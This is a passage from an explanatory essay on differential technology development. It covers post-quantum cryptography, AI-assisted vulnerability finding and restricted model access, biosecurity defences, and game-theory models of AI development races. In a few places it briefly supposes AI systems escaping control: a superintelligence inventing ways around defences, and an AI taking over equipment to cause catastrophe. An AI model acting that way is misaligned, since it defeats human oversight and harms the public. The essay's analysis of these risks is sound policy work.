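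By then there was another reason to hurry. The NSA revealed in its press release that leading AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", a threat it listed alongside quantum computing. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised assuming that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his comments along with a British statement that there is "no immediate threat". The details are still secret, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem is. If the official advice is right, cryptography designed to resist quantum computers will also protect people from discoveries made with AI, a benefit few of its designers could have had in mind.

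This is close to the most favourable case for differential technology development. The danger followed from a known mathematical fact, and cryptographers had a standard technical core to improve and decades to do it. Even so, much of the world hasn't installed the defence, and there are new doubts about its foundations. The most useful precaution may be crypto agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. It protects people even if the experts chose the wrong defence. But buyers need to insist on it early, because some equipment can't change its algorithms after it leaves the factory.

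### The unilateralist's curse in reverse

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for whoever most overestimates a project's value to go ahead alone, and it affects even well-meaning people. If five laboratories independently judge a harmful project, and each has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. That chance approaches 100% as the number of laboratories grows, which is one reason to take the completion conjecture seriously.

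Sandberg points out that the same freedom is an advantage when the project is good. If each of five funders has only a 16% chance of recognising a valuable defensive technology, the chance that at least one will fund it is again 58%. If all five had to agree, it would be about 0.01%. The advantage is greatest for projects that most experts would reject, so it matters especially for long shots.

The funders can't tell which of these situations they are in. In gain-of-function research, for example, some scientists modify viruses to make them more transmissible, and supporters and critics dispute whether the benefits justify the danger. They would also disagree about whether a laboratory that goes ahead despite general disapproval is the one funder with good judgement or the one with bad judgement. It makes sense to let funders act alone when the worst result is wasted money, and to require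 wider agreement when a mistake could kill people outside the project.

The advantage also mostly ends once the technology has been invented. A small group of cryptographers could design ML-KEM without asking anyone's permission, but millions of organisations have to install it.

### Can faster science favour defence?

If separating good technologies from bad ones is so difficult, one could speed up all of science and hope that defences develop faster than threats. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, tested whether faster science is a good idea. His model concerns biology, where he fears that small groups will eventually be able to design deadly viruses. He calls the period after this becomes possible the "time of perils".

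A simple version of the model asks a parent to decide whether to pause science for one year. The time of perils will begin when the parent's child is born, and a pause would delay it by a year. During it, everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying each year. If a lifetime is worth *U*, the pause saves the child *dU*. It also saves another *dU* for the grandchild, who will never exist if the child dies. But the pause makes the grandchild poorer and less healthy. The parent should therefore let science continue if

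2*dU* < (*x* + *y*)*U*,

where *x* is the share of the grandchild's lifetime welfare that comes from the extra income and *y* the share that comes from better health.

Clancy assumes that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%, which makes *x* about 0.125%. He credits science with 56% of the recent rise in life expectancy, which makes *y* about 0.261%. The break-even danger is half their sum, or about 0.2% a year, though it is 0.12% in his preferred, more detailed model. He then estimates the actual danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, about half of them subject experts and half superforecasters (people with good records on short-term questions). Their forecasts imply a danger of 0.002% to 0.04% a year, comfortably below both break-even figures, so science should continue.

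This result leaves out human extinction. Once Clancy includes it, the answer depends on whose forecasts are right, because the experts' estimate of the annual extinction risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, faster science is a bad idea on the experts' figures for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of the world's present welfare, and most people who worry about existential risk value it at far more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the accuracy of such forecasts is a separate problem.

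Everything so far assumes that the danger is permanent once it begins. Faster science looks better if it eventually ends the danger, because people spend fewer years in the time of perils. The experts' forecasts imply that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will rise from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.05%. Clancy treats this as weak evidence, since only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity and they disagreed widely. He also discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which faster growth can reduce total risk because richer societies spend more on safety.

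In the earlier example, the dangerous technology arrived in 20 years and the defence in 30. If all science moves a quarter faster, they arrive in 16 and 24 years, so the dangerous period lasts eight years instead of ten and the chance of disaster falls from 9.6% to 7.7%. But Clancy also considers the possibility that AI companies, working mostly outside academic science, will develop the technology that ends the threat from bioweapons. If faster academic science brings the danger forward to year 16 but the companies' defence still arrives in year 30, the dangerous period lasts 14 years and the chance of disaster rises to 13.1%.

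Speeding up all technology helps less if the danger comes from each new discovery rather than from each passing year, because people will make the same discoveries either way. It is therefore a poor substitute for choosing which technologies to speed up, unless nobody can choose well.

### Objections

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British writer David Collingridge, is that people can shape a technology most easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, it is hard to change. Sandberg adds that the people a technology will affect are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to block a technology early, but less serious for defences and substitutes, which can help while the harmful technology is still in use. Nobody had to foresee climate change in the eighteenth century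 for solar power to be useful today. But a late remedy can't help against a technology that can kill everyone the first time it goes wrong, which is the kind of case that worried Bostrom.

Another objection comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful technologies are so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He guessed that military secrecy lasts perhaps five years, and that any division into useful and harmful subjects would collapse within ten. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society anyway. A five-year lead could be enough to develop a defence.

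Nielsen's doubts are harder to answer because he questions whether people can tell which technologies are defensive. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would have protected Americans, but many analysts feared it would also make an American first strike more tempting, since the Soviet Union could no longer retaliate effectively. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who has it if the victims don't. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, but Bostrom warned against any form that would let one person drastically alter the climate.

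Opinions also change over time. In 2002, when nanotechnology was a more common worry than AI, Bostrom listed superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because they could reduce other risks. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence defensive, though he finds it plausible that defence will eventually depend on it. Bostrom named the idea and still produced a disputable list, so funders should expect to make similar mistakes. Nielsen recommends that people with different views evaluate each project independently and keep re-evaluating it.

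But Nielsen agrees that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. Sandberg thinks people disagree more about a technology's consequences than about what makes it safer. The doubts are strongest for broad categories such as surveillance or intelligence, and much weaker for a specific product that acts directly on a specific danger. For example, a funder can support better screening of DNA orders, to catch customers trying to make a pathogen, without deciding whether biotechnology as a whole is good.

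Sometimes a defense can't be developed until the dangerous technology exists, so slowing the technology also delays the defense. A programmer can't patch a flaw that nobody has found, and alignment researchers can't test a method on a kind of AI system that doesn't exist. Post-quantum cryptography avoided this problem because mathematicians could work out what a quantum computer would do without having one, but most fields have no theory that good. When the dangerous technology has to come first, people can still change how long only a few people have access to it before it spreads. HAWK's designers, for example, learned of the attack weeks before the public did. For AI systems that find software flaws, a head start like this may be the only part of the order that people can still control.

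## Can AI be made to help defenders more than attackers?

AI can help defenders more than attackers if defenders get it first and have enough people to act on what it finds. In 2026 a group of organisations had a head start of about five months with a model unusually good at finding security flaws. In open-source software, the model found flaws much faster than anyone could check and repair them.

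The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. An air filter shifts the balance towards defence because it is useless for spreading a disease. A model that finds software flaws could help either side, so its effect depends largely on who has it and what they can do with the results.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in a 2023 essay. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, differential, decentralised and democratic. Like supporters of differential technology development, he wanted people to speed up technologies that protect, but he also wanted those technologies to spread power rather than concentrate it.

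In *d/acc* (2025), he explained why he wouldn't give up either half. If attack is easy, people must either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who may rule them permanently. Making defence easier therefore protects democracy as well as lives. But a central authority that provides the defence can itself be dangerous. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. He prefers defences that work without assuming "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", such as an air tester that anyone can carry or a vaccine recipe that any modern hospital can follow.

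The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time to build better defences. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people must also slow down the dangerous technology. He replied that he would start with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might need weekly approval from three international bodies, which could only approve all the chips or none. This chip scheme is a form of blocking and would give three institutions a great deal of power, so even the best-known advocate of decentralised defence would accept some central control in an emergency.

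Investors have taken up the defensive part of the idea under the name "def/acc". Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, launched a def/acc programme in 2024 for founders working on problems such as cybersecurity and pandemics. Companies need customers, so they have a strong reason to build things people will use. But customers often won't pay for protection that mostly benefits others. An office owner pays for air filters, for example, but much of the benefit goes to people the workers would otherwise have infected at home. Companies are therefore better suited to providing defences that buyers want for themselves, while other defences probably need public money or regulation.

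### Speeding up chosen AI tools

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, applies a similar idea to AI itself. General progress will eventually make many useful tools possible, but somebody still has to build them and get people to use them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up work on three kinds of tools. Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers, would help people understand what is coming. Coordination tools would help rivals negotiate agreements and verify them. Risk-targeted tools would address particular dangers, for example by automating alignment research, protecting AI models from theft or watching for new pathogens.

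The best way to speed up a tool depends on what is holding it back.

| Obstacle | What a project could do |
| --- | --- |
| Too little training data, or no way to measure success | Collect examples of good work, or write a benchmark for the task |
| A model has the ability but can't yet apply it reliably | Build scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and breaks its work into steps |
| AI companies use their computing power for other things | Persuade companies or governments to set some aside |
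| People can't use the tool or don't trust it | Improve the interface, build a reputation for reliability and prepare institutions to adopt it |

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't think anyone can bring an important tool forward by decades, because the market would produce it within that time anyway. An obviously profitable tool might arrive only weeks or months sooner, but a neglected one might arrive years sooner. Even a few months can be enough to put defenders ahead. If attackers will be able to exploit a weakness in 20 months and defenders will have a tool to repair it in 22, bringing the tool forward by three months turns two months of danger into a one-month lead. If the tool had been due in 40 months, the same effort would still leave 17 months of danger.

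This work might also speed up AI in general, by attracting investors or producing methods useful elsewhere. That matters only if the effect on AI in general is large compared with the effect on the specific tool. AI companies already have so much money and talent that a small team probably adds little to the overall pace, but it could make a big difference to a tool that hardly anyone is working on. If the project in the example also brought the attackers' ability forward by a week, most of the benefit would remain.

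The case for building helpful AI tools is weakest when they need the same skills as dangerous capabilities. A dataset that trains AI to do alignment research may also train it to do research on making AI more powerful. A benchmark for negotiation seems much safer, although a very persuasive AI negotiator could be dangerous too. Judging each tool separately makes more sense than accepting or rejecting them all.

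Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools, and that the share could later rise above half. These figures are guesses. One good argument for them is that people can usually speed up a tool's development without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous tool often requires wide agreement.

### Differential access

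A developer that has built a powerful model can still choose who gets to use it. Differential access means giving defenders a powerful AI capability earlier or more fully than everyone else. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three levels of differential access.

| Approach | Risk from the capability | Who gets access |
| --- | --- | --- |
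| Promote Access | Lower | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage Access | Medium | A controlled group, with some defenders given priority |
| Deny by Default | Higher | A few selected defenders |

IAPS wants defenders to have some access even at the strictest level. Refusing everyone would also deny the capability to people who could use it to repair things, and it would not stop other developers who were about to build the same capability.

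Anthropic has used something like all three levels. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the model its first repair partners received in April, to selected organisations. Security professionals could apply to use weaker models with some of the usual safeguards removed. Business customers could use a public model to scan their own code and suggest repairs.

In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. Choosing these organisations was a reasonable way to protect the most people quickly, but Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the best tools.

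This is defensive acceleration, but it isn't decentralised. One company decides which defenders to trust, and a hospital that isn't on the list has to wait. Buterin's objection to relying on good people at the centre applies here, although publishing the model would have given attackers the same tool at the same time. The repairs fit d/acc better than the restricted access does, because anybody can install a published patch.

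### What defenders did with the head start

The public record of repairs covers Anthropic's scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the early counts of reports and patches from May, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. The table includes flaws of every severity.

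| | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 6.6 flaws for every one that maintainers patched. Some of the later reports were only days old, so the final share should be higher.

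Six outside security firms reproduced possible flaws, judged how serious they were and wrote reports on the real ones. By November they had reviewed 6,376, about a sixth of everything the models had found, and confirmed 94% of those reviewed. Anthropic had yet to report other confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity. It had sent more than 3,000 findings directly to maintainers without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

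In October Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that human checking was still the bottleneck. Sending reports unchecked avoids that bottleneck but leaves the checking to maintainers. That may suit a project with paid security staff, but it works badly for a volunteer with little spare time.

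The security company VulnCheck was much harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted just 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the counts differ because VulnCheck counted flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers had released a patch, even if they never replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck also sells information about software flaws, so it has a reason to judge a competitor's free list harshly.

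Its complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of Curl, a very widely used data-transfer program, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanning service, confirmed six as minor, and were still assessing nine. Anthropic's 94% figure doesn't contradict this, because it covers only findings that outside firms had checked, and it counts a bug as real even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Cornelißen also mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Exaggerated ratings make it harder for busy maintainers to decide what to fix first.

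These public counts leave out most of what the partners did with their own software. When a company such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and fixes it without announcing it, the fix doesn't appear in Anthropic's count. The repair programme may therefore have produced many more than 629 patches, but outsiders can't measure how many more.

There is some evidence that organisations repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair open-source code. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning product, business customers used it with a public model to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as the open-source effort had patched by November. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing code they controlled, without having to go through volunteers. If that is right, giving an open-source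 project a person who can review and release patches could protect more users than giving it a better model.

### How long does a head start last?

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can get a similar model. The clearest sign of this is the release of a similar open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, run and modify, because its developer can't withdraw it or enforce safeguards on every copy. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI (October 2026), found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

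Other measurements suggest the lead could be shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for two slightly older open models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated a gap of 93 days in general ability in December. If cybersecurity skills followed the general trend, defenders would have about half the time Barry estimated.

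The actual head start in 2026 was close to these estimates. Anthropic announced the restricted release on 7 April. By 17 September GLM-5.3 was public and the US government's AI testing centre had assessed it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, that models with similar abilities had "now arrived". The first partners had a head start of a little over five months, and those that joined in June had at most three and a half. In June Anthropic had expected many companies to catch up in 6 to 12 months, but one did so in less than four.

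Even six or seven months isn't long for repairs. Suppose defenders have a lead of 200 days, and it takes 30 days to check a flaw, 14 to write a patch and 60 for most users to install it. That takes 104 days in total, so defenders must find a flaw in the first 96 days for most users to have the patch before attackers catch up. Cutting the checking time to three days would give them 123 days. Finding flaws faster also helps, but only if the checkers and maintainers can keep up.

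Installing security fixes has become more urgent. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could exploit the interval between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. It did so for six Firefox releases at a cost of about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore briefly increase the danger to people who don't have it yet, and developers can reduce that danger by shortening the interval.

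It is less clear how much harm the head start prevented. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He saw little evidence of disaster even though GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month. Later that month, there was a rush of critical flaws and reported attacks that some people called "Black October". Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed attacks using flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

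In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He still expected expensive disruption rather than collapse, and conceded that "fine" would be the wrong word for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. His evidence doesn't show that the head start was unnecessary, because defenders had spent five months making repairs by the time GLM-5.3 appeared and would have been unprepared for a release in April. But the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the repairs prevented one either. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which could mean the flaws weren't very useful or defenders repaired them in time.

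### When more effort favours defence

As AI gets cheaper, attackers and defenders will both be able to search for many more flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that this kind of growth can favour attackers at first and defenders later. They used the example of guarding a border. If both armies are small, the defender has to leave gaps that the attacker can go through. If both armies are ten times larger, the defender may be able to cover the whole border, so the attacker's extra soldiers are less useful.

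A simplified version for software begins with a program that has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each have the same chance *p* of finding any particular flaw, and their searches are independent. Defenders repair a share *f* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The expected number of flaws that attackers can still use is

100*p*(1 − *fp*).

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair half |
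| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair everything they find, better search helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and then it helps defenders. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, better search never helps them. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. That figure isn't the same as *f*, because many reports were recent and attackers may not have found the flaws, but it is low enough to make repair capacity the first priority.

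The model leaves out several important factors. Programmers add new flaws as they write code, so defenders have to keep searching, although they can also use AI to check code before releasing it. The two sides' searches probably aren't independent either. If they use similar AI models and find the same flaws, a defender who searches first and fixes them will leave very little for the attacker to find. VulnCheck reported that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months, which it treated as a sign of waste. If many of those duplicates were flaws that other people had found independently, they are also weak evidence that searches overlap, which would help defenders who act quickly.

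Anthropic hopes that the result will be "a permanent advantage for defenders". Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument makes that plausible for well-maintained software, but much less so for an old medical device that nobody can update. Making flaws easier to find would expose those in the device without fixing them.

### Biosecurity is slower and more physical

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and distributed while the disease spreads. The most attractive biological defences are therefore those that people can install before an outbreak, without knowing which pathogen will cause it.

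Cleaner indoor air is probably the best example. Ventilation and filters remove particles that carry disease, and far-UVC lamps inactivate germs with ultraviolet light that penetrates skin much less than ordinary germicidal light. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) found that the lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98%. Results may differ in places such as schools, and people also catch diseases where there are no lamps. Researchers still need to learn how much the lamps reduce illness in ordinary buildings and how best to control the small amounts of ozone they produce.

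Cleaner air can help end an outbreak without preventing every infection. If each infected person would infect 2.5 others, and cleaner air prevents 40% of those infections, the number falls to 1.5. Masks and staying at home could prevent 40% of the remaining infections and bring it down to 0.9, after which the outbreak shrinks. Filters already work and offer attackers no obvious help, so there is no need to restrict them. The obstacle is paying to install and maintain them in millions of buildings. In 2023 the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for reducing airborne infection, but it only has an effect where building owners choose to follow it or a law requires them to.

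In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA compare each order with known hazards and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many large suppliers already screen, but protection depends on how many of the others do. In 2024, Britain issued voluntary guidance and the United States adopted a framework for federally funded buyers. A May 2025 executive order called for revising the US framework. A supplier that screens carefully pays for it and may lose customers to one that doesn't, so voluntary rules are unlikely to get every supplier to screen.

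Something like differential access has already been used in screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes how researchers discovered that AI-designed proteins could get past screening software. They told suppliers and software makers privately, and the developers prepared improvements before the researchers published. The improved software caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to be dangerous. A small number of organisations could make this repair quickly, whereas changing air systems would involve every office in the world.

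Early detection gives all the other defences more time to work. Public health agencies can test wastewater and samples from travellers. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. If an outbreak doubles every four days, finding it 28 days sooner means finding it when it is 128 times smaller. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a programme to test arriving travellers since 2021 and has also sampled aircraft wastewater. Broad sequencing is still much less common than tests for known diseases, and early detection only helps if officials believe the warning and act on it.

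AI could help defend against pathogens by analysing sequencing data and improving screening, as Forethought suggests. It can't do much to speed up the installation of filters in buildings. If AI makes pathogens easier to design within a few years, that installation could easily be the slowest part of the defence, so there is a good case for starting it before anybody knows how large the threat will be.

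### Do defences have to work everywhere?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI object that a world full of powerful AI would need adequate defences in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic. Excellent cybersecurity, for example, won't stop a pandemic. Advanced AI might also enable kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to release powerful AI widely and rely on defence. Suppose five domains each have an independent 10% chance of a catastrophic failure. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Reducing one domain's risk to 2% is worthwhile, but it only lowers the total to about 36%, which is still very dangerous.

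This objection is much more damaging to defence as a complete strategy than to defence as part of one. Governments and companies can restrict AI in the domains where protection is weakest and widen access where it is strong. A defence can also buy time for an agreement or for alignment research. The five-point gain in the example would be a great success for a single project by the standards of the earlier comparisons. However, no amount of patching or filtration is a substitute for aligning a superintelligence that could invent new ways around them.

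In every domain, a defence also helps only if people adopt it. An air filter, for example, doesn't protect anyone while it is in a warehouse. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list adoption as one of the things a project can speed up, and Anthropic has said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes into use.

Buterin suggests creating a stronger incentive by holding the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A water company might otherwise put off a $50,000 security upgrade indefinitely, but if the upgrade would remove a 1% chance of having to pay $20 million in damages, it would save the company an expected $200,000. Applying the same rule to volunteers who maintain free software would be a mistake, because many of them would stop. They need people to check bug reports before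 sending them, and money for somebody to write the patches.

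## Can cooperation between rivals be made more likely?

Rivals race partly because they expect each other to, so getting them to cooperate requires changing those expectations or making it less harmful to trust a rival who races anyway.

Two hypothetical AI developers each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

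| | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 4 |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, since a developer who broke away would get 6 instead of 10. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer who stopped alone would get 0 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

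If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Holding back is better only if *q* is above 50%. Two developers who each put the other's chance of holding back at 35% will therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

Verification means checking whether a rival is keeping its promises. Suppose it warns a developer who restrains alone early enough to start racing again before falling too far behind, raising that developer's payoff from 0 to 3. Restraint is then worth 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*), and the threshold falls to 20%. The same two developers, with *q* still at 35%, would now restrain. If *q* had started at 10%, they would race even with verification.

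### When trust isn't enough

If the payoff for racing alone is 12 instead of 6, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A developer then does better by racing whether it is certain that the rival will show restraint (12 instead of 10) or certain that the rival will race (4 instead of 0). More trust doesn't help, so cooperation requires a change in the payoffs.

Verification can provide that change if the other side responds when it detects cheating. Suppose there is a 50% chance of catching a cheat early, after which both developers race and get 4 each. Cheating on a restrained rival is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which is less than the 10 from keeping the agreement, so the game is a stag hunt again. With these payoffs, cheating on a restrained rival is worth less than keeping the agreement whenever the chance of detection is above 25%.

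Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how much they would gain by winning alone and how dangerous they think winning would be. Suppose a lone winner gets 20 if its AI stays under control and 0 if it doesn't. Racing alone is worth 12 to a developer who puts the chance of losing control at 40%, but 6 to one who puts it at 70%. With the other payoffs unchanged, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the estimated chance of losing control reaches 50%. Two governments that want the same things could therefore be playing different games because one is more worried than the other. Evidence of danger that both sides believe is one of the better ways to make cooperation possible.

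Analysts disagree about whether the present race is a stag hunt. A 2025 RAND analysis describes a prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it in arguing against racing. The answer may also depend on who the rivals are. Two American companies are subject to the same courts, which could punish either for breaking a promise, but nobody can do that to the United States and China.

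### Five conditions that help

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises the problem they described. A company that cuts its safety testing gains an advantage over its competitors, so they cut theirs too. All the companies end up with less safety than they wanted and in roughly the same relative positions as before.

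Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five conditions that make cooperation easier. One is high trust, meaning a high estimate of *q*. Each of the other four corresponds to one payoff in the stag hunt, and changing any of those payoffs by two points lowers the trust needed for restraint.

| Condition | Change in the stag hunt | Trust needed (50% before the change) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint pays 12 instead of 10 | 40% |
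| Low advantage | Racing alone pays 4 instead of 6 | 40% |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone pays 2 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing pays 2 instead of 4 | 33% |

In this example, protecting a developer who holds back alone helps more than increasing the reward for success. Cheaper safety methods would provide that protection, because a company that used them would fall less far behind its rivals. Askell and her co-authors also wanted people to correct mistaken beliefs about the race. A developer who wrongly thinks a rival is racing will start to race, and the rival will then race as well.

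### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can't make agreements. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

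A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, so they take every precaution. If *e* is 1, each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Start with two teams that don't even know their own skill. If both choose safety level *s*, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *δ* raises its chance of winning by about *δ*/*μ*. Turning a loss into a win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut gains *seδ*/*μ*. It costs *δ*/2, because the AI is less safe in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

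*s* = *μ*/(2*e*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time and has less reason to be careful. The safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Giving two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) more information changes the chance of disaster as follows. A larger *μ* means skill matters more relative to skipping precautions.

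| What the teams know | *μ* = 1 | *μ* = 2 | *μ* = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% | 23% |

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that information increases the risk, which its abstract calls surprising. The reason is clearest when both teams know each other's capabilities. The weaker team will drop all its precautions to catch up, so the stronger one can take only as many as its lead allows, which is almost none if the lead is tiny. Teams that don't know the race is close have less reason to cut their precautions.

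More information doesn't always make disaster more likely. If enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 1, the chance of disaster is about 56% when each team knows only its own skill, and can fall to about 42% when both know everything. The model also has no verification, because no team can observe another's precautions and respond to them. It gives a reason to hide how far ahead a team is, but not whether a team is keeping an agreement. AI companies currently do roughly the opposite, advertising their benchmark scores while outsiders can check little of what happens inside them.

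*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy about progress, which makes it harder for the public to debate the danger. The paper also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Probably few of them were serious contenders, but the model gives some reason to worry about each additional serious one.

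Later models let teams choose more than once. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses one in which two teams decide each round whether to follow safety precautions. A team that ignores them moves faster but may have a disaster and lose everything it gained. Suppose ignoring precautions doubles a team's speed and the final prize is much larger than any profit along the way. Two careless teams then finish in half the time, which doubles their return per round, so they do better than two careful teams if the chance of disaster is below 50%.

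A careless team facing a careful one does even better, because it can take the whole prize. A team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless should therefore be careless unless the chance of disaster is above about 83%. If the chance is between 50% and 83%, both teams would gain from an agreement to be careful, but neither would be careful without one. These figures count only the teams' own losses, so the public would want precautions at much lower levels of risk.

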